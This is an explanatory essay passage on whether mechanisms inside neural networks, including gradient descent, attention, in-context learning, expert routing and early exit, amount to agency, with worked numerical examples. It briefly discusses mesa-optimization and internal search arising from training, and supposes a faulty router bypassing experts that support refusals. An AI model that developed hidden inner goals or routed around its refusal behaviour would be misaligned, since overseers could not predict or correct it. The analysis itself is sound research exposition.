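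Their more serious objection is that the same behaviour may fit several slightly different goals. A mouse that approaches a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and adding a condition to any of these goals produces another. A defender of the causal test can partly answer this, because an experimenter can swap the cheese for other food and see whether the mouse still comes. Each experiment rules out some descriptions, but there are always more, so someone has to decide which differences are worth testing.

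When two mice choose at the same moment and each one's best move depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains loops, and the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits the practical use of these methods for AI systems that interact with people and with each other.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, since the networks only sorted points into groups, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers' design might explain the result.

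They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system rather than an underlying property of the system. They would prefer to watch behaviour emerge in realistic simulations with many agents, but they accept the existing measures as practical tools as long as researchers state their assumptions. Orseau and colleagues never claimed to have an objective measure either, so the disagreement is smaller than the title suggests.

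### Gradient descent as a hard case

*Gradient descent* is the standard way to train a neural network. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The square-root program does this with a single parameter x and the loss (x² − 2)².

At x = 1.6, the slope of the loss is about 3.6, so the program lowers x by 0.0036. If someone changes the loss to (x² − 3)², the slope at 1.6 becomes about −2.8, and the program raises x instead, moving toward 1.732. The change alters how the program's steps affect the loss, and the program takes different steps in response, so by the causal test it looks like an agent whose whole world consists of parameters.

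Suppose the loss stays the same but a fault reverses every step, so that an instruction to lower x raises it. The program still calculates a slope of 3.6 and issues an instruction to lower x, but x moves further and further from the answer. The program is like the thermostat with a cooler attached.

Whether the program is an agent depends on what its policy includes. If the slope is an observation, the policy is "subtract 0.001 times the slope". That rule is the same in both experiments, so the program isn't an agent. If the policy includes calculating the slope, then the policy changed in the first experiment, and the program has at least a limited kind of agency.

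The other tests also give conflicting results. If each step is treated as a choice between up and down, ten upward steps are the only best sequence from x = 1, so the program gets the maximum goal-directedness score of 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. But a ball rolling into a valley could score equally well if someone labelled its direction a decision. In the agent-device comparison, the device model should win as long as it includes the update rule, because that rule predicts every step exactly, while "it wants a low loss" predicts only the direction.

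### Drawing the boundary round one component

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every attribution of agency has this difficulty. According to the paper, an agent must have four properties, including being an individual distinct from its surroundings and being the source of its own actions. To decide whether a system has any one of these properties, an observer must make a commitment that the paper considers arbitrary, such as where to draw the system's boundary. Together these commitments form a *reference frame*, and a system is an agent only relative to such a frame.

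Kenton and colleagues largely agree, since their method may classify a variable differently depending on which other variables the model includes. A defender of the tests can reply that speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet people still measure it. Once two researchers agree on the boundary and the variables, the causal test has a definite result that either can check. But the defender has to give up the idea that a system is or isn't an agent regardless of how anyone describes it.

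A poor choice of boundary can hide a system's incentives. In an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) predicts the reward for each action, and another (the actor) picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic is optimized only for accurate predictions and the actor only for high ratings from the critic, but together they form one agent that tries to obtain reward by changing the world. Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world.

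Products built on language models raise the same issue. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a learned model inside an engineered program, which stores the memory, grants permissions, runs the tools, and controls when to retry or stop. The same model can be reliable in one such program and erratic in another. If someone swaps what two of its tools do, the model may detect the swap and change which tool it calls, but only if the program reports the tools' results back to it. The causal test could therefore give opposite results for the same model in different programs.

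The boundary can also enclose a single part of a network, such as a switch that determines which layers run. If an engineer swapped the effects of the switch's two settings after training, the switch would behave as before and so fail the test. If the boundary also included the training procedure, further training would probably make the switch reverse its choices, and the combined system would pass. Kenton and colleagues see this as typical of simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

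## Attention: weighting information within one pass

Attention comes first on Gwern's list of actions internal to a computation, and most large language models depend on it. It is one of the easier mechanisms to check for choices because it has only three short steps.

### Queries, keys and values

In a *transformer*, the network design behind most large language models, each token enters a layer as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention mixes in information from the other tokens. In the version that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors. Loosely speaking, the *query* describes what information would be useful at this position, the *key* describes what kind of information the token has, and the *value* is the information it passes on. To update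 one token with query q, the layer then does the following:

1. It scores every token i by how well its key matches the query: sᵢ = (q · kᵢ)/√d, where d is the length of the vectors and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using the *softmax* function: wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
3. It adds up the values in those proportions: output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

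Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 64 numbers. If the entries are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product of two such vectors has a variance of 64, so its typical size is about 8. Dividing by √64, which is 8, reduces that to about 1.

In the sentence "The cup fell off the table because it was wobbly", the query for "it" might give scores of 2 for "table", 1 for "cup" and 0 for "fell", with the other words left out for brevity. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output is 14.2.

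An attention layer does the same multiplications whatever the sentence is, and it gives some weight to every word available to it. "Branching" is therefore not quite the right word for attention, though it fits a network that selects which of its sub-networks to run and skips the others.

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory forward, use a simpler device called a *gate*. In one common form,

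g = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) and new memory = g × old memory + (1 − g) × candidate,

where s is a learned weighted sum of the current input and the old memory, and the candidate is what the network would store if it started afresh. If s is 2, then g is 0.88. An old memory of 5 and a candidate of 1 then give a new memory of about 4.5. A softmax over two items with scores of 2 and 0 gives the same 0.88, so this gate amounts to attention over two items, the old memory and the new candidate.

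### What training selected and what the input determines

During training, gradient descent searched an enormous range of possible settings and arrived at matrices that produced attention weights useful for predicting the next token. At run time the matrices are fixed, and the layer computes the weights from the input using the formula above. It doesn't try other weights, such as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and keep them if the prediction improves.

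Softmax compares the tokens with each other, since raising the score of "cup" lowers the weight of "table", but it compares them only by how well their keys match the query. The values play no part in the weights, so the weights don't measure how good the output would be if the layer used a particular token. If an engineer swapped the values of "table" and "cup" after the layer had computed the keys, the output would rise from 14.2 to 18.5, but the weights would not change. Attention on its own therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' causal test, as does the switch that determines which layers run.

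### Attention as a step that lowers an energy

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to think this account is incomplete. A *Hopfield network* is a model of memory that stores a set of patterns and assigns each possible state a number called its *energy*, which is low near the stored patterns. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a pattern, each update lowers the energy until the state settles, ideally on the original.

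Ramsauer and colleagues designed a new energy for patterns x₁ to x_N and a state ξ:

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ + a constant.

The update that lowers the energy replaces the state ξ with ξ_new = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where the xᵢ are the stored patterns and the weights w are the softmax of β xᵢ · ξ. If the state is a query, the patterns are keys and β is 1/√d, these are exactly the attention weights. A transformer layer then applies one more matrix to turn the result into values.

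For example, let the patterns be the single numbers 2, 1 and 0, and let the state and β both be 1. The scores are 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, so the new state is 0.67 × 2 + 0.24 × 1, or about 1.58. The energy, leaving out the constant, falls from −1.91 to −2.13. More updates would bring the state to about 1.82, where the energy reaches its minimum of −2.16, but a transformer layer makes only one.

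They proved that the energy always levels off under repeated updates, and that a single update gets very close to a stored pattern if that pattern is different enough from the rest. The patterns in the example are too similar for one update to do this.

They also examined BERT, a pretrained language model, by counting how many tokens it takes to cover 90 per cent of a head's weight. A *head* is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer. In the example above, two of the three tokens are enough. Many heads in the early layers spread their weight over more than half of the tokens, while heads in the last layers mostly needed between a thirty-second and an eighth of them. These counts measure how broadly each head averages, but they don't establish whether training favoured those heads because they lower an energy.

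*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) confirms that the equality is exact for a single update. But when the values differ from the keys, as they generally do, the output may not be a point where the energy settles. A transformer also passes its vectors through a limited stack of different layers and doesn't usually repeat one update until the energy settles.

Extending the energy to a whole network takes further assumptions. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) lists three in the usual analysis, and partly relaxes the first two: symmetric weight matrices, a single head, and layers so fine-grained that they act like continuous time. Trained matrices need not be symmetric, as *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) acknowledges. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) describes a model designed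 so that every step follows the slope of one energy. Its designers replaced the usual value matrices with a product of the query and key matrices and used the same weights at each step.

*Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) is more favourable to the energy view. It derives ordinary softmax attention from a *free energy*, a quantity that physicists use to trade off low energy against disorder. Softmax gives the weights that maximise the weighted average of the token scores plus the *entropy* of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. With token scores of 2, 1 and 0, this sum is 2.00 when all the weight is on "table", 2.10 for equal weights and 2.41 for the softmax weights.

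So by this score the layer always produces the best possible weighting. It does so without calculating the 2.00 or the 2.10, much like the program in the discussion of *Selection vs Control* that finds a minimum by algebra. The weighting is optimal only as a way to spread weight for a given set of scores, and it can still lead to a bad prediction.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The second objection starts from *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Given "cheval: horse, chien: dog, chat:", a model will probably continue with "cat". *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the network fits a small model to the examples as it runs.

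Their construction uses *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. The prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, followed by a new input x. The small inner model is y = Wx, with W starting at 0. One step of gradient descent on the average squared error, with step size η, gives the prediction

Wx = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x).

This is also the formula for linear attention, with the example inputs as keys, their answers as values and the new input as the query, so the same multiplications can be interpreted either way.

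Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the rule is "multiply by 3", and the new input is 3. With η = 0.2, the layer computes 0.1 × (3 × 3 + 6 × 6) = 4.5, half the correct answer of 9. It also subtracts the inner model's predictions from the two example answers, leaving errors of 1.5 and 3. A second layer does the same with these errors and adds 0.1 × (1.5 × 3 + 3 × 6) = 2.25, bringing the prediction to 6.75. Each further layer halves the remaining error.

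This proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training produces them, the researchers trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of new, randomly generated problems of this type. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, they could average its weights with the constructed ones without losing accuracy. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was looser for networks with softmax and the other standard parts of a transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues stressed that they had studied only small networks and simple problems, and that gradient descent might be one of several mechanisms behind in-context learning.

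Those networks had trained on exactly the kind of problem used to test them. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence. A new random rule generated each sequence, so a network couldn't succeed by memorizing one. A single linear layer again learned to perform one gradient step almost exactly.

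The evidence for complete seven-layer transformers is less direct. As sequences grew longer, their errors fell in almost the same way as the errors from seven steps of a constructed algorithm. The researchers could also predict the next item from the transformers' activations more accurately at each successive layer. A different algorithm could produce similar curves, so this evidence is weaker than a match between the weights.

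The early layers had learned to pair each item with the one after it, which is correct for sequences. When the researchers gave the network a list of unrelated questions, each followed by its answer, it mistakenly also paired each answer with the next question, as if one followed from the other. Its error rose for a while before it began to fall. The network was fitting its inner model to the kind of problem it was trained on, and it had no way to detect that the problem had changed.

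Researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers learn. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a theoretical result from Ahn and colleagues that supports gradient descent. In a simplified setting, the best possible weights carry out one step of gradient descent, rescaled to fit the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead for a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the error and so needs fewer steps. In both accounts, the network reduces an error on the examples in its prompt.

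The case is much weaker for language models. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the labels of the most similar examples without any fitting. *When Context Sticks* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that larger models rely mainly on a few attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Such a model may be recognizing a familiar task more than learning a new one.

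Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that any model trained to predict varied sequences must adapt to its context, whatever its architecture. Improvement over the course of a prompt is therefore not evidence of gradient descent in particular.

### Lowering an error without comparing options

A network that takes several gradient steps on an inner model seems to do on a small scale what its training procedure does, and von Oswald and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. This is a fair objection to the phrase "mere branching", at least for the small networks they studied. It is also a modest example of the difficulty Millidge raised, in which a function learned during training solves each new problem by optimization.

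Still, the process is very limited. The number of layers fixes the number of steps, and the process adjusts only a rule for predicting the next number. It also isn't robust in Flint's sense. In the worked example, if someone changed the running prediction from 4.5 to 10 after the first layer, the later layers would still add the same amounts as before, about 4.5 in total. The network would finish near 14.5, whereas Flint's square-root program would have recovered from a change like this.

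The constructed network also never compares two settings of W. To compare options, a system needs at least two candidates, a score for each, and a next step that depends on which score is better. A transformer might do this somewhere in its layers, and researchers have looked for planning inside game-playing networks, but neither the attention formula nor the gradient step requires it.

Softmax loses nothing by not comparing alternatives, because its formula always gives the best weights. A gradient step has no such guarantee, because its size suits only the problems the network was trained on. When von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained layer on larger inputs than those used in training, its error grew rapidly, as did the error of ordinary gradient descent with the same step size.

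The worked example behaves the same way. If the examples are (3, 9) and (6, 18), the rule is still "multiply by 3", but the first step now moves W from 0 to 13.5. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 40.5, when the correct answer is 9, and the average loss on the two examples rises from about 101 to about 1,240. A program that compared the two settings would have kept W at 0 and tried a smaller step, but the attention layer passes 40.5 on to the next layer.

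## Expert routing: choosing which parts of a network run

A *mixture-of-experts* layer is closer to real branching than attention is, because it leaves most of its parameters unused on any one token. In an ordinary transformer layer, the output of attention goes into a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many of these networks, called *experts*, and a small component called the *router* picks a few of them for each token. The language model DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token.

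### Scores, weights and the experts that run

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, designed the modern form of the layer. It handles each token in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives every expert a score.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and discards the rest.
3. Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1.
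4. The k chosen experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs in those proportions.

Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The exponentials of the two highest scores are 7.39 and 2.72, so the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the two experts output the single numbers 10 and 20, the layer's output is 12.7. The other two experts don't run. Shazeer and colleagues also added random noise to the scores to help spread tokens across the experts, but the standard router that *Variational Routing* (2026) describes always picks the same experts for the same vector.

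Gwern counts expert routing as one of his actions internal to a computation, and it involves more of a choice than attention does. The router scores several experts and runs those with the highest scores. But it calculates the scores before any expert has run, so if an engineer replaced an expert with a low score with a perfect one, the router would still not run it. Demski's selection processes can try an option and measure how good it is, whereas a router runs only the experts it has selected and gets no feedback on them.

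The router also scores experts one at a time, not in combination. A router that picks 6 experts out of 384 has about 4.3 trillion possible sets to choose from, but it computes only 384 scores. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the router in DeepSeek-V3 uses only the token's current vector and does not predict what that vector will become.

### Training a discrete choice

In the example with four experts, raising the third expert's score from 0 to 0.1 has no effect, because the expert still doesn't run. Raising it past 1 replaces one expert with another. The choice therefore gives gradient descent no useful slope. Shazeer and colleagues relied on the weights, which change smoothly with the scores of the chosen experts. Some earlier researchers had used on-off switches trained by reinforcement learning.

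*Router Drift Control* (2026) works out the slope of the loss for each score while the choice of experts stays fixed. For a chosen expert j, it amounts to

slope = wⱼ × δ × (Eⱼ − y),

where wⱼ is the expert's weight, Eⱼ is its output, y is the layer's output, and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to y. For every other expert the slope is zero.

If the layer should have output 15 and the loss is the squared error, then δ is 2 × (12.7 − 15) = −4.6. The slopes are about 9.1 for the first expert and −9.1 for the second. A step of size 0.01 lowers the first score to 1.91 and raises the second to 1.09, and the output moves to about 13.1. Training thus compares the two experts by their results, which the router never does at run time. But it compares only the experts that ran, so this step would not show whether the third expert would have output exactly 15.

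Shazeer and colleagues believed that k had to be at least 2. With their formula, a single chosen expert has a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the weight provides no gradient for adjusting the score. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, avoided this by applying softmax to all the scores before discarding any. The top expert in the example then has a weight of 0.64, which still depends on its score. In one comparison, their single-expert model reached a set level of quality in 65 hours, compared with 81 hours for a model with two experts per token, though it wasn't faster in every setting.

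### Why routers collapse onto a few experts

Early in training, one expert may be slightly better than the rest. The router sends it more tokens, so it learns faster and attracts more tokens. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router tended to settle on the same few experts, a problem that *Conditional computation in neural networks* (2024) calls *expert starvation*. An expert learns nothing from tokens it doesn't process, so ordinary training does little to help a neglected expert catch up.

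One remedy is a *balancing loss*, a penalty for uneven use. Fedus and colleagues used

penalty = α × N × Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is 0.01. With four equally busy experts, the part after α equals 1. If one expert takes 70 per cent of the tokens, the others take 10 per cent each and the probabilities match these shares, it rises to 2.08. Training can then reduce the penalty by lowering the probability of the busy expert. But this may mean sending a token to an expert that handles it less well, and DeepSeek warns that too large a penalty harms performance.

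Fedus and colleagues also limited how many tokens each expert could take. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and 25 per cent spare capacity, the limit is 312 tokens per expert. If the router sends 700 tokens to one expert, 388 of them skip the layer, so how a token is processed can depend on unrelated text in the same batch. In their experiments, usually fewer than 1 per cent of tokens skipped the layer for this reason.

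Designers can also reverse the choice and assign each expert the tokens that score highest for it. According to *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), this balances the load perfectly and allows some tokens to have more experts than others. If four experts each take four tokens out of eight, the average is two experts per token, but one token might get all four and another none. The whole group of tokens must be available before the selection is made, which is awkward when a model is writing one token at a time.

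### DeepSeek's feedback controller

DeepSeek-V3 instead balances the load mainly by adjusting each expert's *bias*, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts but leaves out when calculating the weights. After each training step, the training program lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount.

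For example, suppose three experts have scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.54 for a certain kind of token, and the router picks two. The first has its fair share of tokens, the second has too many and the third too few. After six steps, the second expert's adjusted score is 0.544 and the third's is 0.546, so the third now runs in place of the second. The router still calculates the third expert's weight from the original scores, as 0.54/(0.60 + 0.54), or about 0.47.

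Like a thermostat, the training program is a controller in Demski's sense. It regulates how often each expert runs, not how well the expert predicts. It works only during training, and DeepSeek turned it off for the last 500 billion of the 14.8 trillion training tokens by setting the size of the corrections to zero. The biases are constant when people use the model, so they don't respond if an unusual run of documents overloads an expert. DeepSeek therefore keeps spare copies of experts to share the work.

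The controller's advantage probably comes from letting one text use some experts heavily as long as use evens out across the batch, and may not depend on the feedback itself. In models with a billion parameters, DeepSeek measured a loss of 2.258 with a penalty that balanced the experts within each text, and 2.253 with either the controller or a penalty that balanced them across a whole batch of texts. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak penalty within each text, so the common claim that it has no balancing loss is wrong, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

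DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek (2026) introduced as a preview, has the same controller at a much larger scale. It uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. For each token, a layer runs 6 of its 384 experts, plus a separate expert that always runs. The small bilingual models in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), with 16 or 32 experts per layer, use almost the same rule.

The first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead use *hash routing*. A fixed formula converts the token's identification number into a set of experts, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in "river bank" and "central bank". This routing is a lookup and involves no learned scores.

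During training, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and routing in the other layers seemed to make these jumps worse. DeepSeek found that it could prevent them by using a slightly older copy of the parameters to choose the experts and the current parameters for everything else. It used this method only for a while after each jump and reported that performance didn't suffer, though it doesn't fully understand why the method works.

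### What routers respond to

The evidence is mixed on whether experts specialise in subjects such as law or biology, as their name suggests. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a strong statistical link between experts and parts of speech. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examined 10,000 tokens in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a modified router. The router sent 78 per cent of the tokens from computer code to one expert and 71 per cent of the proper nouns to another, but spread punctuation and words like "the" much more widely.

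A learned router can also use context to choose experts, which a hash can't do. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used another modified design to compare the experts chosen for the word "bank" in a phrase about a river and a phrase about finance. The two cases shared only 14 per cent of their experts at the first two routing steps and 33 per cent at the third. This was a very small test, with one word in two phrases.

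Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it had its largest effect and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in one sentence. The language model then used this description to try to tell 10 passages in which the expert was active from 10 in which it wasn't. Most descriptions had an *F1 score* above 0.8. This score combines the share of the model's "active" labels that were correct with the share of active passages it found, and a perfect score is 1.

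They also tested 30 experts in a model called OLMoE on new sentences written to fit the descriptions. The expected expert was usually among the eight that did most to promote the right word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the tested expert out 80 per cent of the time. That figure is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per token, so it leaves out any given expert 87.5 per cent of the time on average.

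*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) disputes that an expert has one role. The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of simpler features, on OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one group. The average was about 11 groups in both models, compared with 16.6 for a random assignment. One expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

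When Lasy and colleagues tested Herbst and colleagues' method on gpt-oss-20b, its descriptions scored only 0.38. Descriptions that listed each expert's separate uses scored 0.49, and lists of typical tokens scored 0.30. Much of the drop from 0.8 may come from the test, because a judge that always answers "active" scores 0.67 when half the passages are active but only 0.26 when 15 per cent are, as in Lasy and colleagues' test. The two accounts are also partly compatible. Herbst and colleagues looked at the passages where an expert's effect was greatest, and an expert could have one narrow role in those passages and many weaker, unrelated uses elsewhere.

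Experts don't seem to need clearly separate tasks for a model to perform well. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training spread each task over many experts, with or without a balancing loss. Tasks matched experts clearly only when the researchers added a loss that encouraged it, and accuracy was similar in all three cases. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* cites work in which random routers that never learn do as well as trained ones. An expert can learn to handle whatever tokens it receives, so some of the specialization may come from experts adapting to the router rather than from the router matching tokens to suitable experts.

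### Does a reward in training give a router a goal?

So far, the routers have learned mostly by predicting text. A router that learns from a reward for the final result is a harder case, because its training resembles that of a game-playing agent.

Often the router is one part of a larger model that learns this way. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) describes a language model with experts in which an automatic checker scores only the final answer. The tokens are the actions that earn the reward, and a router in such a model can learn only through its effect on their probabilities. The signal for each routing choice is very weak. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with routers, so a 1,000-token answer involves 58,000 routing choices, which would all share one score. One method in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) records the experts that an earlier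 version of the model used and makes the current version reuse them during the update.

In *Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, picking an expert is an action that training rewards. The router takes the current observation, the goal and the task history as input and picks the expert that will produce the agent's next action. It is trained with REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely if the result was better than expected. Suppose two experts each have a probability of 0.5, the router picks the first, and the reward is 1 when the average is 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, the first expert's score rises by 0.1 and the other's falls by 0.1, which raises the first expert's probability to about 0.55.

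Once training ends, the router no longer receives a reward. Suppose engineers trained a second router to copy the first one's choices, and it ended up with identical parameters. Given the same inputs, both would make the same choices by the same calculations. If the first has a goal at run time, so does the second, which never received a reward. Training with a reward is therefore not enough to give a router a goal. Even without a goal, a faulty router could make a system behave unsafely, for instance by bypassing experts that help the system refuse harmful requests.

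The history is still useful as evidence, because training on reward favours whatever parameters produce high reward, and in a varied environment these could include the kind of internal search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A single-matrix router cannot search, since it only multiplies once and takes the highest scores. But its input comes from other parts of the network, which might already have computed what to do. The phase-aware router, for example, receives the observation and the goal after a language model has processed them.

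Researchers could apply Kenton and colleagues' causal test by telling an agent in a simulated kitchen that "open" and "close" have swapped effects, then checking whether the router switches experts when the goal requires it. If it did, they would still have to find out where the adjustment happened. They could record the vector that reaches the router before and after the change. If the language model had already produced a different vector in response to the new information, the router might only be applying the same fixed matrix to it, and the agency would belong to the larger system.

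## Early exit: choosing how long to compute

An expert router chooses which parts of a network run, but it usually runs the same number of experts for every token, so an easy token gets as much computation as a hard one. *Early exit* instead varies the amount of computation. Gwern counts it among the actions internal to a computation, and it looks more like a decision than routing does, because stopping early saves time but may reduce accuracy.

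### Stopping when the network is confident

A transformer with eight layers normally sends each token's vector through all eight before it predicts the next token. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) lets the computation stop sooner. After each layer, the program calculates a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program outputs the most probable token and skips the remaining layers.

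One such score is the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.6. After the first layer, "noon" has a probability of 0.4 and "six" has 0.3, so the gap is 0.1 and the second layer runs. After the second layer, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.7 and the program outputs "noon" without running the other six layers. Schuster and colleagues also tried measuring how little the vector had changed since the previous layer, and training a small classifier to estimate whether the last layer would pick the same token.

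When a token stops early, the network never computes its vectors for the remaining layers, but later tokens need those vectors for attention. The program copies the token's last computed vector into those layers instead. To measure the harm from copying, the researchers stopped each token at the first layer whose prediction matched the final layer's. When summarizing news articles, the model then used an average of only 1.53 of its 8 layers, and its score for overlap with human summaries barely fell, from 38.32 to 38.24. No practical rule can match this, because knowing the final layer's prediction requires running all 8 layers.

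To set the threshold, they started high and lowered it in small steps until a statistical test could no longer confirm that quality was within a chosen tolerance. This guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that average quality stays within the tolerance, provided that later prompts resemble the test prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap score cut the average to 1.73 layers per token and made summarizing about 3.5 times as fast. But it roughly doubled the arithmetic in that part of the model, because it required probabilities for the whole vocabulary after every layer. It was faster only because the next layer could start during that calculation. The classifier used an average of 2.3 layers, doubled the speed and reduced the arithmetic by a fifth. The score based on changes in the vector often did worse than using the same number of layers for every token.

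### Graves's halting rule and the price of a step

Training can also produce the stopping signal itself. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network update its memory several times for each input. After each update the network outputs a *halting value* between 0 and 1, and it stops once these values add up to at least 0.99. For example, with halting values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7:

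1. After the first step the total is 0.1, so the network continues.
2. After the second step the total is 0.4, so it continues.
3. After the third step the total is 1.1, so it stops.

The last step's weight is the *remainder*, which is 1 minus the sum of the earlier values, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The network's output is the average of its three intermediate outputs, weighted 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The *ponder cost* is the number of steps plus the remainder, or 3 + 0.6 = 3.6.

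Without some limit, training would favour taking as many steps as possible. Graves therefore added the ponder cost to the training loss:

total loss = prediction error + τ × ponder cost,

where τ is the price of computation. If τ is 0.01, the three steps add 0.036 to the loss. Like a router's choice of experts, the number of steps gives gradient descent no useful slope, but the remainder changes smoothly. Raising the first halting value from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the remainder to 0.5 and the cost to 3.5. If training raises it as far as 0.69, the total reaches 0.99 after two steps, and the cost drops suddenly from about 3.01 to 2.31. Graves ignored these jumps when calculating slopes.

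The prediction error can pull the other way. For a halting value before the last step, leaving out the effect on the memory passed to the next input, the slope of the total loss is

δ × (yₙ − y_N) − τ,

where yₙ is the output at that step, y_N is the output at the last step, and δ is the slope of the error with respect to the averaged output. Suppose the network estimates the probability that a string contains an odd number of ones, which it does. Its three outputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the average is 0.71. With the usual logarithmic error, δ is −1/0.71, or about −1.41, and the slope for the first halting value is about 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Training will lower that value and give more weight to the later, better outputs. If all three outputs had been 0.9, only the −0.01 would remain, and training would raise the value until the network stopped sooner.

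Graves tested the method on a version of this odd-or-even problem, with up to 64 ones or minus ones to count. A network limited to one step was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 per cent, and the more successful networks took more steps when there was more to count. The benefit was smaller for sorting numbers, where the best networks cut the error from 12 to 6 per cent but needed about nine times as much computation. On text from Wikipedia, extra steps hardly improved predictions.

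The exact form of the penalty on computation matters. Graves also tried penalizing the *expected* number of steps, treating each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step. Training then produced networks that kept this penalty low but still ran many steps, which Graves had wanted to prevent. For example, a network might produce halting values of 0.98 at the first step, 0 at the next eight and 0.9 at the tenth. The expected number of steps is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 10, or about 1.16, although the network runs ten. The tenth output has very little weight, but the network makes it so large that it dominates the weighted average of the outputs.

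In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) also criticized the original penalty for extra steps, because it adds errors and steps together despite their different units and because results depend heavily on τ. In their network, each halting value is the probability of stopping at that step if the network hasn't stopped already. The values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 now give probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44 for stopping at the first three steps, with 0.19 left for later ones. In use, the program makes a random draw at each step to decide whether to stop, then returns the output of the step where it stops, without averaging.

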